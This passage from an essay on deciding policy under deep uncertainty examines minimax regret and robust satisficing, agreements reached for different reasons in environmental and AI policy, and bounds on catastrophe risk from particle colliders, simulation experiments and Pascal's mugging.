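*Minimax regret* is the rule of choosing the policy whose largest regret is smallest. The reserve's largest regret is $108 billion, because if the chance of the catastrophe is 1 in 500, the government could have gained $110 billion instead of $2 billion. The deflection system's largest regret is $51.9 billion, which occurs if the chance is 1 in a million. The survey's largest regret is $10.8 billion, so the survey is the best policy under this rule.

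Schwartz, Ben-Haim and Dacso (2011), in *What Makes A Good Decision?*, recommend *robust satisficing*. The chooser decides what outcome would be good enough, then looks for the policy that achieves it in the widest set of circumstances. If "good enough" means that a policy covers its own cost, the chooser would pick the reserve, which does so under all four estimates, while the survey does so under three and the deflection system under two.

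Three rules applied to the same table lead to three different policies. Robust satisficing can lead to any of the three, depending on what counts as good enough. If a policy has to gain at least $3 billion, the survey passes most often. If the total expected loss, including the loss from the impact, has to stay below $95 billion, only the deflection system passes every time. The minister and the astronomer could therefore agree to leave the probability open and still disagree about which rule to use.

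### Hidden probabilities in robust satisficing

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, examine whether robust satisficing actually avoids using probabilities. They see the rule's appeal, since a policy that is best according to someone's best guess may be disastrous under other estimates that the evidence doesn't rule out. But analysts haven't yet used the rule long enough to show that it leads to better decisions over the long run, so the case for it has to rest mainly on argument.

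To say that a policy is good enough under "more" of the estimates, we need to decide how much each estimate counts. If they count equally because each is equally likely to be right, we have assigned a probability to each estimate, and we can combine them all into a single probability. For the four estimates in the table, this is their average, about 1 in 1,290. The survey has the highest expected value at that probability, so the panel could have maximised expected value in the usual way, without the special rules.

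Mogensen and Thorstad suggest a possible reply, that none of the estimates is the correct one. The evidence may be so vague that even an ideally rational person would hold the whole range at once. If so, the weights don't measure how likely each estimate is to be right. Mogensen and Thorstad are unsure how convincing this is, partly because supporters of RDM often describe the probabilities as unknown, which suggests that there is a correct one. The reply also fails when analysts count futures instead of estimates, as they did in California. Exactly one future will happen, so counting all 200 equally looks very much like treating them as equally likely.

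They view the "good enough" part of the rule more favourably, and defend it by treating each estimate as a voter. A simple voting rule would choose the policy that is best under the most estimates. In the table that is the survey, which is best under two of the four estimates. But suppose astronomers propose two slightly different surveys, one a little better at 1 in 10,000 and the other at 1 in 1,000. Each now gets one vote, and the survey loses its lead although it is no worse than before. Robust satisficing avoids this problem because each estimate can count in favour of every policy that is good enough under it.

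This works only if the standard stays the same when new policies are added. RDM analysts usually call a policy good enough if its regret is small, so adding a policy can change which of the existing policies pass. Mogensen and Thorstad prefer a fixed standard, especially for catastrophes. If the Earth became uninhabitable and nothing could have prevented it, every policy would have zero regret, but the outcome would still be a catastrophe. They acknowledge that another voting method may be even better.

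### When to plan for the worst

If people used maximin for every decision, they would never cross the road. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner therefore proposed in 2006 that governments should use it only when four conditions hold. He took three from John Rawls: the decision-makers have no reliable information about the probabilities, they care little about gains beyond the minimum that maximin guarantees, and the other options have possible outcomes that they could not accept. Gardiner added that the outcomes they consider must be realistic.

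The risk from the large asteroids doesn't meet the first condition, because astronomers have measured it. The risk from AI may meet it if Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can justify a probability of extinction. They use this point to argue against restrictions, but maximin might favour restrictions for the same reason. They could answer that AI doesn't meet the second condition, because people care a great deal about the medicines and wealth it may bring. They could also say that extinction from AI isn't realistic, but that would be a judgement about its probability.

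*There is no core to precaution* (2009) casts doubt on Gardiner's claim to have found one principle behind our intuitions about caution. It argues that several different practices from navigation match those intuitions better, and that nobody can rank these practices from weak to strong. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* separates two reasons for attending to the worst case. One is that we don't know the probabilities and should act as if they were unfavourable. The other is that bad outcomes deserve extra weight whether or not we know the probabilities. Measuring the asteroid risk removes only the first reason, so a government might still pay more for deflection than expected value recommends.

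### The futures left off the list

Gardiner's requirement that outcomes be realistic leads to the main objection to all these methods, which is that somebody has to decide which futures or estimates to include, and "realistic" or "plausible" largely means "not too improbable". The California study covered six kinds of uncertainty, but not nuclear war. Omitting it was reasonable, but only if such a war is unlikely or no water plan would help in one.

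The choice of policy can depend on whether a single estimate is on the list. The panel left out the astronomer's estimate of 1 in 100. Adding it raises the survey's largest regret from $10.8 billion to $250.8 billion, while the deflection system's stays at $51.9 billion, so under minimax regret the panel would now choose the deflection system. The panel would have to agree that 1 in 100 belongs on the list, but not that it is likely to be right.

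Maximin is even more sensitive to which estimates are on the list. All three policies do worst when an impact is most likely, so maximin leads to the same choice as assuming the highest estimate is correct. That choice is the survey if the highest estimate is 1 in 1,000 and the deflection system if it is 1 in 500. The switch comes at about 1 in 610, the same probability at which the policy with the best expected value changes. People who disagree about the highest estimate to include are therefore disagreeing about how likely an impact is.

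The same thing happens if the panel lists events instead of estimates. With only "impact" and "no impact" on the list, the deflection system has the smallest worst-case loss, about $20 trillion compared with $50 trillion for the survey. If the panel adds a future in which somebody uses the system to steer an asteroid into the Earth, at a cost of $100 trillion, the deflection system has the largest worst-case loss of the three policies, and maximin picks the survey. The rule ignores how likely misuse is compared with a natural impact.

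Kalra and colleagues sensibly advise planners to consider futures outside the range of the climate models, because the models rest on the same knowledge and may share the same mistakes. But planners could always add a more extreme future, so they need some idea of likelihood to decide where to stop.

### Finding out what the choice depends on

Supporters of RDM can reply that it was meant to show which of these judgements matter, not to abolish them. Lempert (2014), in *Embedding some benefit-cost concepts into decision support processes with deep uncertainty*, proposes starting with a wide range of views and finding which combinations change the ranking of the policies. Mogensen and Thorstad describe an early example. Lempert and a colleague compared a carbon tax alone with a carbon tax plus subsidies for clean technology. After searching 1,611 futures, they mapped the results against two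 probabilities: that climate change would do great damage, and that the economy would depart from standard assumptions about how people learn about new technologies and how the costs of those technologies fall. The tax plus subsidies was better when both probabilities were moderate or large. Someone who disagreed with choosing it could see which probability to dispute.

In *Characterizing Uncertain Sea Level Rise Projections to Support Investment Decisions*, Lempert, Sriver and Keller (2012) analyzed whether the Port of Los Angeles should strengthen its facilities against an extreme rise in sea level. They first identified the scenarios in which the investment would be worth its cost, and only then gathered scientific evidence to help the port judge whether those scenarios were likely enough to justify investing.

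A US and Canadian board did something similar when it reviewed the rules for releasing water from Lake Superior. Boating, shipping, power and environmental groups said which lake levels they could not accept, and analysts worked out which climates would produce those levels under each set of rules. Only after that, the analysts estimated how plausible those climates were, using different sources to give a range of probabilities. Some board members trusted the climate models and others the historical record, but they still narrowed the choice to two plans that did well across a very wide range of climates. Both plans would fail in some quite plausible climates, so the board also recommended monitoring the lakes and adapting the rules over time.

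The reply is good, but it means giving up claim (c), that one can fully rank the policies with no view of the probability. Like a break-even probability, the method narrows the question people must settle, for example to whether an impact is more likely than 1 in 610, but the minister and the astronomer would still disagree about that.

The method works best when no single future matters vastly more than the others. In California, a bad future meant expensive water, and the agency could reasonably accept 25 bad futures to avoid 95. An asteroid impact would cost 2,000 times as much as the deflection system, so the panel's decision depends almost entirely on whether it takes the astronomer's estimate seriously enough to include.

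## Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

Two people may accept all the same facts and probabilities about a rare fly and still disagree about whether it matters for its own sake or only for its use to people. Telescopes can show whether an asteroid is coming, but no observation can settle this disagreement, which is philosophical. The separation claim looks more promising for this kind of disagreement than it did for disputed numbers, because people have long agreed on laws without agreeing on what makes them right.

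### Incompletely theorised agreements

An *incompletely theorised agreement* is an agreement on what to do among people who disagree about why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein introduced the term, and describes two kinds in *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007). The first is agreement on abstract phrases such as "freedom of speech", which people writing a constitution can accept even though they often disagree about which speech they mean. The second is agreement on particular rulings and practices among people living under a constitution. For example, two judges may both hold that the police cannot jail a man for carrying a rude placard, though one cares about his dignity and the other about open debate.

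People who disagree about theory can often still agree about what to do. Philosophers test their theories against judgements that nearly everybody shares, so rival theories tend to give the same answers in ordinary cases. Judges have little time to settle philosophical questions, and a narrow ruling lets them decide against one side without rejecting its whole view of life. The Universal Declaration of Human Rights rested on a similar kind of agreement. The philosopher Jacques Maritain recalled members of one commission explaining that they agreed about the rights "on condition that no one asks us why".

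Sunstein defends these agreements mainly as a way for people with limited time to act together, which leaves room for deeper argument when they have more time. He doesn't claim that agreement makes an outcome right. The judges may all share a prejudice. Their earlier rulings may also conflict, or treat similar people differently, and then the judges need a more general principle to decide which rulings to keep.

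### Valuing nature for itself or for people

The philosopher Bryan Norton made a bolder claim about environmental policy. *Anthropocentrists* think nature has value only because of what it contributes to human values, while *nonanthropocentrists* think animals, species or ecosystems also have value in themselves. Norton's *convergence hypothesis*, restated in *Convergence and Contextualism* (1997), is that anyone who considers the full range of human values, present and future, will choose policies that a consistent and reasonable nonanthropocentrist can also accept.

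A company that wants as much timber as possible this year is no counterexample to Norton's claim, because it does not consider "the full range" of human values. It ignores future generations and everything people get from a forest besides wood. Norton's own position, *weak anthropocentrism*, counts beauty, solitude and awe as human values. He has worked to protect wolves so that people in the future can love them as he does. He expects the two sides to agree because human beings are large, complex animals whose well-being is closely linked to that of other species.

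If Norton is right, the decision doesn't depend on the philosophical premise, just as it doesn't depend on a probability when one policy is best whatever the probability is. Afeissa, in *The Transformative Value of Ecological Pragmatism*, quotes him as saying that the two theories make "little or no difference to practice". Norton went further after working with officials at the US Environmental Protection Agency. In *Convergence, Noninstrumental Value and the Semantics of 'Love'* (2008), he blames the dispute on a distinction between intrinsic and instrumental value that he traces to Descartes, and describes the convergence hypothesis as only a "patch" for people who still think in those terms. This approach is called *environmental pragmatism*, and it advises leaving metaphysics out of policy discussions, starting from a particular problem, and looking for actions that serve many values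 at once.

### Cases that divide the two sides

Westra (1997) objects in *Why Norton's Approach is Insufficient for Environmental Ethics* that weak anthropocentrism gives no answer in difficult cases. The philosopher Holmes Rolston gives several such cases in *Converging versus Reconstituting Environmental Ethics*. He accepts that everyone wants clean air and water but doubts that this agreement covers all of environmental policy.

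Ducks swallow spent lead shot along with the grit they need for digestion and die slowly of lead poisoning, which was killing two to three million ducks and geese a year. Ducks breed so fast that their numbers hardly changed, so hunters had just as many to shoot. Steel shot costs slightly more and wears out guns slightly faster. Somebody who counts only human interests therefore has little reason to require steel shot, but the ducks' suffering is a strong reason for anyone who thinks it is bad in itself.

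For more than a decade, researchers at the University of Pennsylvania gave primates severe head injuries to study the injuries people suffer in sport and car crashes. The work probably had long-term benefits for people, which count under Norton's hypothesis. The government stopped paying for it after the public learned what the researchers were doing. Rolston thinks the protesters succeeded because they thought the treatment of the animals was wrong, not because they thought it served people badly.

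He also mentions the Delhi Sands flower-loving fly, which stood in the way of a Californian hospital and an industrial development with 20,000 jobs. Rolston predicts that Norton would discover a human birthright to hear the fly buzz. He is joking, but he is also seriously accusing Norton of stretching "human values" to fit each new case. If the term can include any reason anyone might have for caring about a fly, the two sides will always converge, but only because one side has adopted the other's values without saying so.

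Norton fairly answers part of this by pointing out that his critics reinterpret evidence too. When an anthropocentrist says that he loves wolves, they insist that he must be pursuing his own interests, much as a cynic explains away every act of kindness. But Norton's reply doesn't help with the ducks. He has also conceded, in a passage Rolston quotes, that the interests of people and other species only "usually" converge. A government would then have to know whether its case was an exception, and it could hardly find out without asking what each premise implied for that case.

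Brian Steverson raises a different objection in *Contextualism and Norton's Convergence Hypothesis* (1995), arguing that Norton can't promise to protect every species because he wants communities to decide each case in its context. Norton replies that this counts against convergence only if nonanthropocentrists think no species may ever go extinct. That is a fair reply, but a "reasonable" nonanthropocentrist who demands less is also easier to agree with.

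Some apparent convergence is really compromise. In Norway, Norton found farmers who accepted some wolves and deep ecologists who accepted compensation for the farmers and the removal of problem wolves. Rolston says that people who compromise each get part of what they want, rather than wanting the same thing as people who converge do. The difference may not matter when they first agree, but people who compromised still have a reason to reopen the deal when they think they can do better.

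The philosopher Katie McShane argues that even if the two theories recommended identical actions, they would still differ over how we should feel about nature. Such feelings matter to policy because people's motives affect how long an agreement lasts. Rolston imagines John, who saves whales because he admires them, and Jack, who saves them because he sells boat trips to people like John. Both support the same policy, but Jack would lose his reason to support it if the tourists stopped coming.

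### A survey in Vermont

Norton calls convergence an empirical hypothesis, so it should be possible to test it by asking people what they value and which policies they support. Manning, Valliere and Minteer (1999) did this in a survey reported in *Values, Ethics, and Attitudes Toward National Forest Management*. In 1995 they mailed questionnaires to 1,500 Vermont households chosen at random from telephone directories. About 270 were undeliverable, and 612 people replied, about half of those who could have received one.

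The respondents rated 11 reasons for valuing the Green Mountain National Forest, from scenery to timber. They also rated 42 statements representing 17 environmental ethics, such as "all living things have a right to exist" and the view that nature matters because it improves our lives, and gave their opinions on 15 statements about managing the forest.

Most participants in the Vermont study accepted both human-centred and nature-centred ethics, and most wanted the government to manage the forest for a wide range of benefits and protect its ecology. Two of the researchers later concluded that the results support a general version of Norton's hypothesis.

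But people's reasons also predicted their policy views rather well. Their ethics alone explained about 47% of the variation in attitudes to forest management, and their ethics and values together explained about 60%. If people's reasons made no difference to their policy views, both figures would be close to zero.

The detailed results fit Norton's view better. People who strongly believed in a right to exist tended to favour ecological management, and so did people who thought nature important for the quality of human life. Those on the other side tended to see nature as a storehouse of raw materials, to think humans fundamentally different from the rest of nature, or to see caring for nature as a religious duty. The main division in Vermont was therefore partly between broad and narrow ideas of what people get from nature, rather than between valuing nature for itself and valuing it for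 people. This is roughly what Norton would expect.

The survey is a weak test of the hard cases, though. Someone who holds both kinds of ethic can support ecological management for both reasons without choosing between them. Most of the policy statements were also general. On a scale from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree), respondents averaged 1.84 on managing the forest for many benefits instead of timber alone, but 3.24, close to the middle, on whether the economic vitality of local communities should have the highest priority. They found it easier to agree on the general aim than on what to give up for it. And among 960 randomly chosen Colorado residents, a person's position between the human-centred and nature-centred views did predict how they thought managers should treat national forests.

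### A proposal for AI policy

Stix and Maas proposed using incompletely theorised agreements in AI policy in *Bridging the Gap* (2021). They worried about a split between researchers who emphasise near-term concerns, such as biased software and surveillance, and those who emphasise the long-term dangers of much more advanced systems. They thought the two groups often exaggerated their differences and could support many of the same policies.

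For example, someone worried about the next election and someone worried about whether society will be able to think clearly in a future crisis both have reasons to want policies against AI-generated disinformation. Similarly, limits on technology that shapes people's beliefs would protect privacy now and might also prevent one generation from using AI to impose its values on all later ones. Stix and Maas add that such rules could stay relevant for a long time, because they would be useful whether or not AI advances.

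Stix and Maas think agreements of this kind are most suitable when governments urgently need to act and the parties are not close to settling their theoretical differences. Both conditions require judgement, and someone who thinks that AI is developing slowly, or that the dangers are imaginary, may see no urgency. Stix and Maas admit that they are assuming urgency and that others might contest it. So the two groups can leave open why AI is dangerous, but they still need some shared view of whether it is dangerous enough to act on now.

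Stix and Maas also acknowledge that an agreement may suddenly collapse if AI changes quickly, because nobody has worked out where the parties' reasons diverge. An early agreement on one policy may also cut short a conversation that would have led both groups to prefer another. The worst result would be an agreement only on vague principles, such as "responsible" AI development, which would hide the disagreement without producing a policy. They therefore advise sticking to concrete measures, or what Sunstein calls particular practices, such as a certification scheme with named safety tests.

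*The AI Safety Debate Needs AI Skeptics* (Salvaggio, 2025) describes something close to that worst result. At conferences on AI risk, Salvaggio found people using words such as "safety" and "responsibility" to create "a temporary overlap between conversations rooted in incompatible world views". Salvaggio says these neutral-sounding words came from people who think that artificial general intelligence, AI able to match people at most intellectual work, is inevitable. Anyone who questions that premise seems to be bringing politics into a technical discussion. As a result, people discuss laws to stop such an AI controlling society and avoid discussing how much control AI companies have.

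This is one participant's impression, and Salvaggio's low opinion of the technology has dated badly, but the complaint doesn't depend on that opinion. People who agree to leave a premise open may still use language that assumes it is true. If they do, they effectively decide against those who reject the premise, without any debate.

Others are more open about the disagreement. Watney writes in *A Long Sequence of Small, Correct Decisions* that readers needn't be completely convinced AI will improve explosively fast to see the need to prepare, since people buy fire extinguishers without expecting a fire. This treats sceptics better, but the argument depends on probabilities again. Buying a fire extinguisher is sensible because it is cheap and houses do burn down.

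### When the parties have to apply what they agreed

Suppose the Norwegian farmers and ecologists agree that wardens may remove "problem wolves". A farmer counts any wolf that kills a sheep as a problem, while an ecologist may count only a wolf that keeps coming back. The agreement doesn't define the term, so each will naturally interpret it according to their own reason for accepting the policy.

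A limited budget can also divide people who support the same policy. Suppose a law protects a marsh, which cleans a town's water, and some dunes, which hold the last population of a rare fly. Protecting each costs $1 million a year, but the legislature provides only $1 million in total. People who value nature for its usefulness will keep the marsh. People who value species for their own sake may keep the dunes, since the plants and animals in the marsh also live elsewhere. They agree on every fact, and they all still think the original law was good. A philosophical disagreement can therefore reverse a ranking, just as the minister and the astronomer's disagreement about probability did.

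The parties can protect themselves by settling details in advance. They could define a problem wolf as one that has killed sheep on three occasions, name a referee, and decide which site to keep if the budget falls. The space agencies did this when they set their thresholds for asteroid warnings years before they needed them. But settling each detail brings the parties closer to the argument they were trying to avoid, and they may be able to agree on the law only if they leave the budget out. An agreement for different reasons is therefore most useful for a policy that needs few later decisions, such as a ban on one well-defined substance, and least useful for one that somebody has to renew, fund and reinterpret every year.

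### Reasons owed to the people a policy restricts

A government has to justify its policies to people who never agreed to them, as well as to those who negotiated them. Many liberal philosophers hold that a state may restrict people's freedom only for reasons those people could reasonably accept. Narayanan and Kapoor apply this principle to AI, arguing that governments should not limit freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. If they are right, officials who leave a premise out of the negotiations may still have to defend it in public.

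One reply is that citizens don't all need the same reason to accept the policy, as long as each has a good one. In a related argument about whole societies, John Rawls held that people with different religions and philosophies can support the same principles of justice, each from within their own beliefs. He called this an *overlapping consensus*.

Royal Chitwan National Park in Nepal is a hard test of the reply. The park protects Bengal tigers in a lowland region whose population, by Rolston's figures, grew from 36,000 in 1950 to 8.6 million in 1991. About half were desperately poor. The army enforces rules that bar local people from living in the park, grazing cattle there or cutting timber freely. Rolston thinks the tigers should have priority because the species has value in itself, and he expects that local people would vote to remove the tigers if they could.

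The government can offer villagers another reason to accept the park, since tourists pay to see the tigers and 30% of the park's tourist income goes to village committees. But this reason isn't good enough for a family that would gain more from grazing cattle in the park than it gets from the tourists. The government must then pay that family more, find some other benefit, or explain why tigers matter enough to keep a hungry family off the land. Support from tour operators and conservationists doesn't help, because they aren't the ones giving up grazing land.

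Suppose the government only wants to count the tigers from their footprints. Conservationists want to know whether the species is recovering, tour guides want to know where to take visitors, and farmers want to know whether tigers are coming near their fields. Counting tigers doesn't restrict what anyone can do, and a taxpayer who has no interest in tigers loses very little. The government can go ahead with the count without settling what a tiger is worth in itself.

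The park's officials might be tempted to talk only about tourism and not mention their belief in the value of tigers. Rolston admits that he would do something similar before a legislature, using Norton's human-centred arguments to win votes for wetlands or endangered species. He says he would "stoop to conquer" and might afterwards owe the legislators and the public an apology for assuming that they couldn't follow the better argument. The officials' silence would also carry a practical risk, because if the tourists stopped coming, they would have to defend the park with a reason they had never given.

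The shared reason must also justify the whole restriction. Lead shot can remain in the flesh of a duck that somebody eats, so even a hunter who doesn't care about ducks has a reason to accept a ban on hunting them with it. Suppose the government also wants to ban lead shot for target practice beside a pond where nobody hunts and from which no lead reaches anyone's food or water. The hunter's reason doesn't support that ban, so the government would have to argue that the suffering of ducks matters.

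## Policies that only the risk claim can justify

Some policies against catastrophe can be justified only by the risk they address. Cancelling a physics experiment because it might destroy the Earth sacrifices money and knowledge, and if the danger is imaginary, nobody gets anything in return. The side benefit B is zero, so the separation claim does not apply.

Cancelling the experiment also removes all of the risk that it would have created. The share r is therefore 1, and the break-even probability is simply

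p* = C / L

When L is the loss of everyone on Earth, p* is tiny, so the argument is about whether anyone can show that the real probability is even smaller.

### A collider that might destroy the Earth

Physicists designed the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC), at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State, to smash gold nuclei together at almost the speed of light. Before it opened, some people worried that it might make a dangerous *strangelet*, a small clump of matter that contains strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A strangelet could destroy the Earth only if five things were true. Strange matter would have to be stable, some strangelets would have to be negatively charged, and the collider would have to be able to make those. They would then have to survive slowing down in ordinary matter and absorb nuclei in a runaway reaction. Physicists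 have good theoretical arguments against the first three.

Cosmic rays have caused similar collisions for billions of years, yet the Moon has survived and stars don't turn into strange matter at any noticeable rate. Two groups of physicists, one led by Wit Busza and the other by Arnon Dar, used this evidence to calculate upper bounds on the chance of a catastrophe in ten years of operation. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, multiplies such bounds by the six billion people then alive.

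| Evidence | Upper bound on the risk | Expected deaths at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| Moon, least cautious assumptions | 1 in 50 billion | 0.12 |
| Stars (Dar's main bound) | 1 in 50 million | 120 |
| Moon, more cautious assumptions | 1 in 500,000 | 12,000 |
| Moon, most cautious assumptions | 1 in 100,000 | 60,000 |

Dar's bound of 1 in 50 million on the risk is not enough on its own to show that the collider was acceptable. Kent thinks no government would have authorised the collider if it had been certain to kill 120 people, whatever physicists might have learned from it. Anyone who dislikes risk should think a 1 in 50 million chance of killing everybody is at least as bad.

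Both groups had made their results sound much more reassuring than they were. Dar's group said that the collider could safely run for 500 million years. That is 50 million ten-year periods, and if the risk in each were as high as the group's bound, the chance of destroying the Earth at some point would be about 63%. Busza's group at first wrote that a bound of about 1 in 10,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". After Kent objected, the group withdrew the phrase, improved its bounds and declined to say what level of risk was acceptable, saying that the theoretical arguments were convincing enough by themselves.

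Kent later suggested how the mistake might have happened. On the group's first calculation, if a catastrophe at the collider were nearly certain, cosmic rays would have produced at least 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon. The Moon's chance of surviving would then be about e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, which is effectively zero. But if the chance of catastrophe at the collider were 1 in 10,000, cosmic rays would have produced only about one dangerous strangelet there, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e⁻¹, or 37%. The Moon's survival therefore rules out a high risk but is only weak evidence against a risk of 1 in 10,000.

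All these figures are upper bounds, and the real risk may well be zero. Kent asks whether we would go ahead if the risk were exactly as high as the bound. If we wouldn't, we need a further argument to reassure us. This is a fair test of the bounds, but it doesn't show how dangerous the collider was.

Kent also compares the collider with nuclear waste. British rules aimed to keep the risk from a waste site below about one in a million per year, for accidents that might kill about five people. To be equally strict about six billion deaths, a government would have to keep the risk below about 10⁻¹⁵ per year. Counting the people who might live over the next billion years lowers the limit to 10⁻²².

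One objection is that these limits ignore the benefits of the experiment. Kent accepts this in part, but replies that the comparison with 120 certain deaths already allows for the benefits, since people would refuse to accept those deaths despite the benefits. We can also count the benefits directly. If cancelling the collider would waste $1 billion, and each life is worth $7 million, the cautious figure that Shulman and Thornley used for Americans, then L is $42,000 trillion and p* is about 1 in 42 million. Dar's bound is just below p*, while the most cautious bound from the Moon is about 420 times p*. A government that relied on these bounds would have to examine the physics to decide which assumptions about strangelets to accept.

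Kent recommends agreeing on an acceptable bound on the risk well before anyone proposes a particular experiment, and involving experts who have no stake in it. As with the space agencies' asteroid thresholds, this would help only if people also trusted the risk calculation they compared with the bound.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Even a correct-looking calculation can have a hidden flaw. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that its argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A is "the safety argument is sound", the probability we need is

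P(X) = P(X|A)·P(A) + P(X|not A)·P(not A)

where P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. The argument looks solid, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that it contains a serious flaw, and if it does, a 1 in 1,000 chance that the catastrophe happens. Then

P(X) = (1/1,000,000,000 × 0.999) + (0.001 × 0.001) ≈ 1/1,000,000

The risk is a thousand times higher than the report's figure, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the report had put the risk at one in a trillion, this higher estimate would barely change.

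A 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 papers if they all checked papers as closely as the top journals do. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time, even though lives depend on it. Dar's argument has around 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step means a chance of about 0.3% that the argument contains an error.

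The RHIC had been running for five years when Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom found a gap in the case for its safety. People can only observe that their own planet has survived, so the Earth's survival is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Tegmark and Bostrom corrected for this and still put the risk below one in a trillion per year. The episode supports Ord and colleagues, since experts had missed a flaw in an important safety argument, but it also shows that a flawed argument can have a true conclusion.

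The hardest number to estimate is P(X|not A), the chance of catastrophe if the safety argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider at CERN, Ord and colleagues suppose that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. P(X|not A) would then have to be below 0.15%, which they think would be overly bold to assume without further argument.

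Such an argument may exist, because a mistake in the safety report doesn't make strangelets more dangerous. Suppose that each of the first three conditions for a strangelet catastrophe has a 1 in 100 chance of being true, given the ones before it. P(X|not A) is then at most one in a million. If the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000, this term adds at most one in a billion to the risk. These numbers are invented too, but they show that the result depends on how plausible the mechanism is to begin with. However, a mistake in physicists' basic theory could undermine both the safety report and the reasons for thinking the mechanism implausible.

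Independent arguments help with this. A 2008 study of the LHC made three arguments that any tiny black holes the collider produced would be harmless, and all three would have to fail before there was any danger. First, the black holes would evaporate at once. Second, if they didn't, they would probably be unable to lose their electric charge, which they would have to do to be dangerous. Third, even if they lost it, either they would take longer to consume the Earth than the planet will naturally last, or similar black holes made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

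### Ending the world by discovering that it is a simulation

Collider scenarios start from physics that people can study. In *The Termination Risks of Simulation Science*, Greene discusses a danger that depends on a much larger premise, that our world is a computer simulation.

Greene starts from Bostrom's argument that we may be living in a computer simulation. A future civilisation might run detailed simulations of its ancestors, and a single computer could perhaps simulate all of human history a million times a second. If the simulated people were conscious, they would vastly outnumber everyone else. So at least one of three things is true: almost all civilisations die out before they can run such simulations, almost none want to, or we are probably living in one. Bostrom recommends dividing our confidence roughly equally among the three, which makes the chance that we are simulated about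 one in three.

If we are simulated and begin to run ancestor simulations, our simulators' computer would have to do all the calculations for them and for any simulations nested inside them. Programmers today usually stop a program that is about to exhaust a computer's resources. The simulators could instead alter our world, for example by making our computers fail, but this might ruin it as a study of how history could have gone. They may well find it simpler to switch us off.

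Greene imagines a computer scientist, Margaret, who has written a program that runs millions of simulations of her past life. It ends any simulation in which the simulated Margaret decides to run the program. Running it is worth 1 to her if she is the real Margaret and −1 if she is simulated, and not running it is worth 0. The simulated Margarets have the same reasons as the real one, so they will probably make the same choice. If she runs the program, she is therefore almost certainly one of the millions of simulated Margarets who will die. The expected value of running it is close to −1.

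That calculation treats her choice as evidence about who she is. *Causal decision theory* counts only what a choice causes, and some of its supporters think it gives Margaret no stable answer. The more certain she is that she will run the program, the more reason she has not to, and vice versa. Greene considers running it irrational in any case.

If Margaret can count on herself to refuse, she can infer that the real Margaret refused too, so no simulations exist and she is safe. Greene thinks the same may be true of humanity, so we should believe that our world is unsimulated but still refrain from building ancestor simulations if we ever get the chance.

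Greene also worries about experiments that could reveal that we are in a simulation. In 2012 a group of physicists proposed looking for signs of one in high-energy cosmic rays. Greene compares this to finding out whether a gun is loaded by playing Russian roulette. We would learn little from a normal result, because a good simulation could have no detectable traces. An abnormal result would show that we are simulated, and might spoil the simulators' research by changing how we behave. Greene argues that such experiments may do more harm than good on average, and that scientists who want to run them must first address the risk, but doesn't demand a ban. The premise is that nobody should run an experiment unless it is exceedingly unlikely to destroy us.

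A reply in *Erkenntnis*, which also published Greene's paper, disputes almost every step of the case against the experiments. The simulators may be simulated themselves, and so might be especially interested in what happens when people find out. Finding out that we are simulated might also change very little, since wars, climate change and work would continue, and many religious people already believe that somebody created the world. Even if it did change history, people in an unsimulated world could come to believe the same thing by mistake, so the simulators could still learn something useful about such a world.

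The critics then consider someone who accepts none of this but still wants to avoid the experiments as a precaution. They answer that the simulators might be waiting for a discovery and might shut down worlds where no one makes one. If the mere possibility of disaster is a reason to avoid the experiments, it is also a reason to run them.

An example with invented numbers shows how much this matters. It combines Bostrom's one in three with an even chance that the simulation is for research, a 1 in 10,000 chance that an experiment reveals it, and a 1 in 10 chance that the simulators then end our world. The experiment then carries a risk of 1 in 600,000, more than 80 times Dar's bound for the collider. But if there is also a 1 in 10 chance that the simulators will end a research world that does *not* make the discovery, the two risks cancel exactly. If that chance is 2 in 10, the experiment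 makes us safer. The policy depends on which of these two guesses about the simulators' motives is larger, and nobody has evidence about either.

Greene could answer that the argument never relied on mere possibility, and that researchers today do abandon experiments that go off course. Their behavior is some evidence, but the critics have given plausible reasons why simulators might react differently. Greene's case against building ancestor simulations is somewhat stronger. Nested simulations would use more computing power, so this part of the risk comes only from building them. The case still assumes both that we are simulated and that our simulators manage their computers roughly as we do.

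### Arguments that rest on the stakes

Greene denies that this reasoning resembles Pascal's Wager, the argument that we should try to believe in God because the possible reward is infinite. Greene's stakes are finite, so the probabilities still matter. But if finite stakes are large enough, they can dominate the decision even when the probability is tiny.

In a story by Bostrom, an unarmed stranger persuades Pascal to give up his wallet. Russell (2022) adds a sequel and reviews the story's numbers in *Planning for Pascal's Mugging*. The stranger claims magical powers and offers 1,000 quadrillion days of happy life. Pascal thinks the chance that the stranger is honest is only one in ten quadrillion, and he values the wallet as much as one happy day. The expected gain is 100 days, so Pascal accepts. If he had been more suspicious, the stranger could have promised more. Eliezer Yudkowsky named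 this problem *Pascal's mugging* in 2007. It is the standard example of a *Pascalian argument*, in which an enormous stake outweighs a tiny or ungrounded probability.

Russell shows that Pascal can protect himself only up to a point by allowing for mistakes in his estimates. Suppose half of all muggers have a 10⁻¹⁶ chance of being honest and half have a 10⁻²⁰ chance, and Pascal cannot tell them apart. Whatever he guesses about a particular mugger, he should use the average, about 5 × 10⁻¹⁷. With this correction, he should refuse a mugger who seems relatively honest and offers just enough for an apparent profit of 50%, because the offer is really worth about three-quarters of the wallet. But a mugger who seems less honest has to promise 10,000 times as much for the same apparent profit, and Pascal should accept that offer, because it is really worth about 7,500 wallets.

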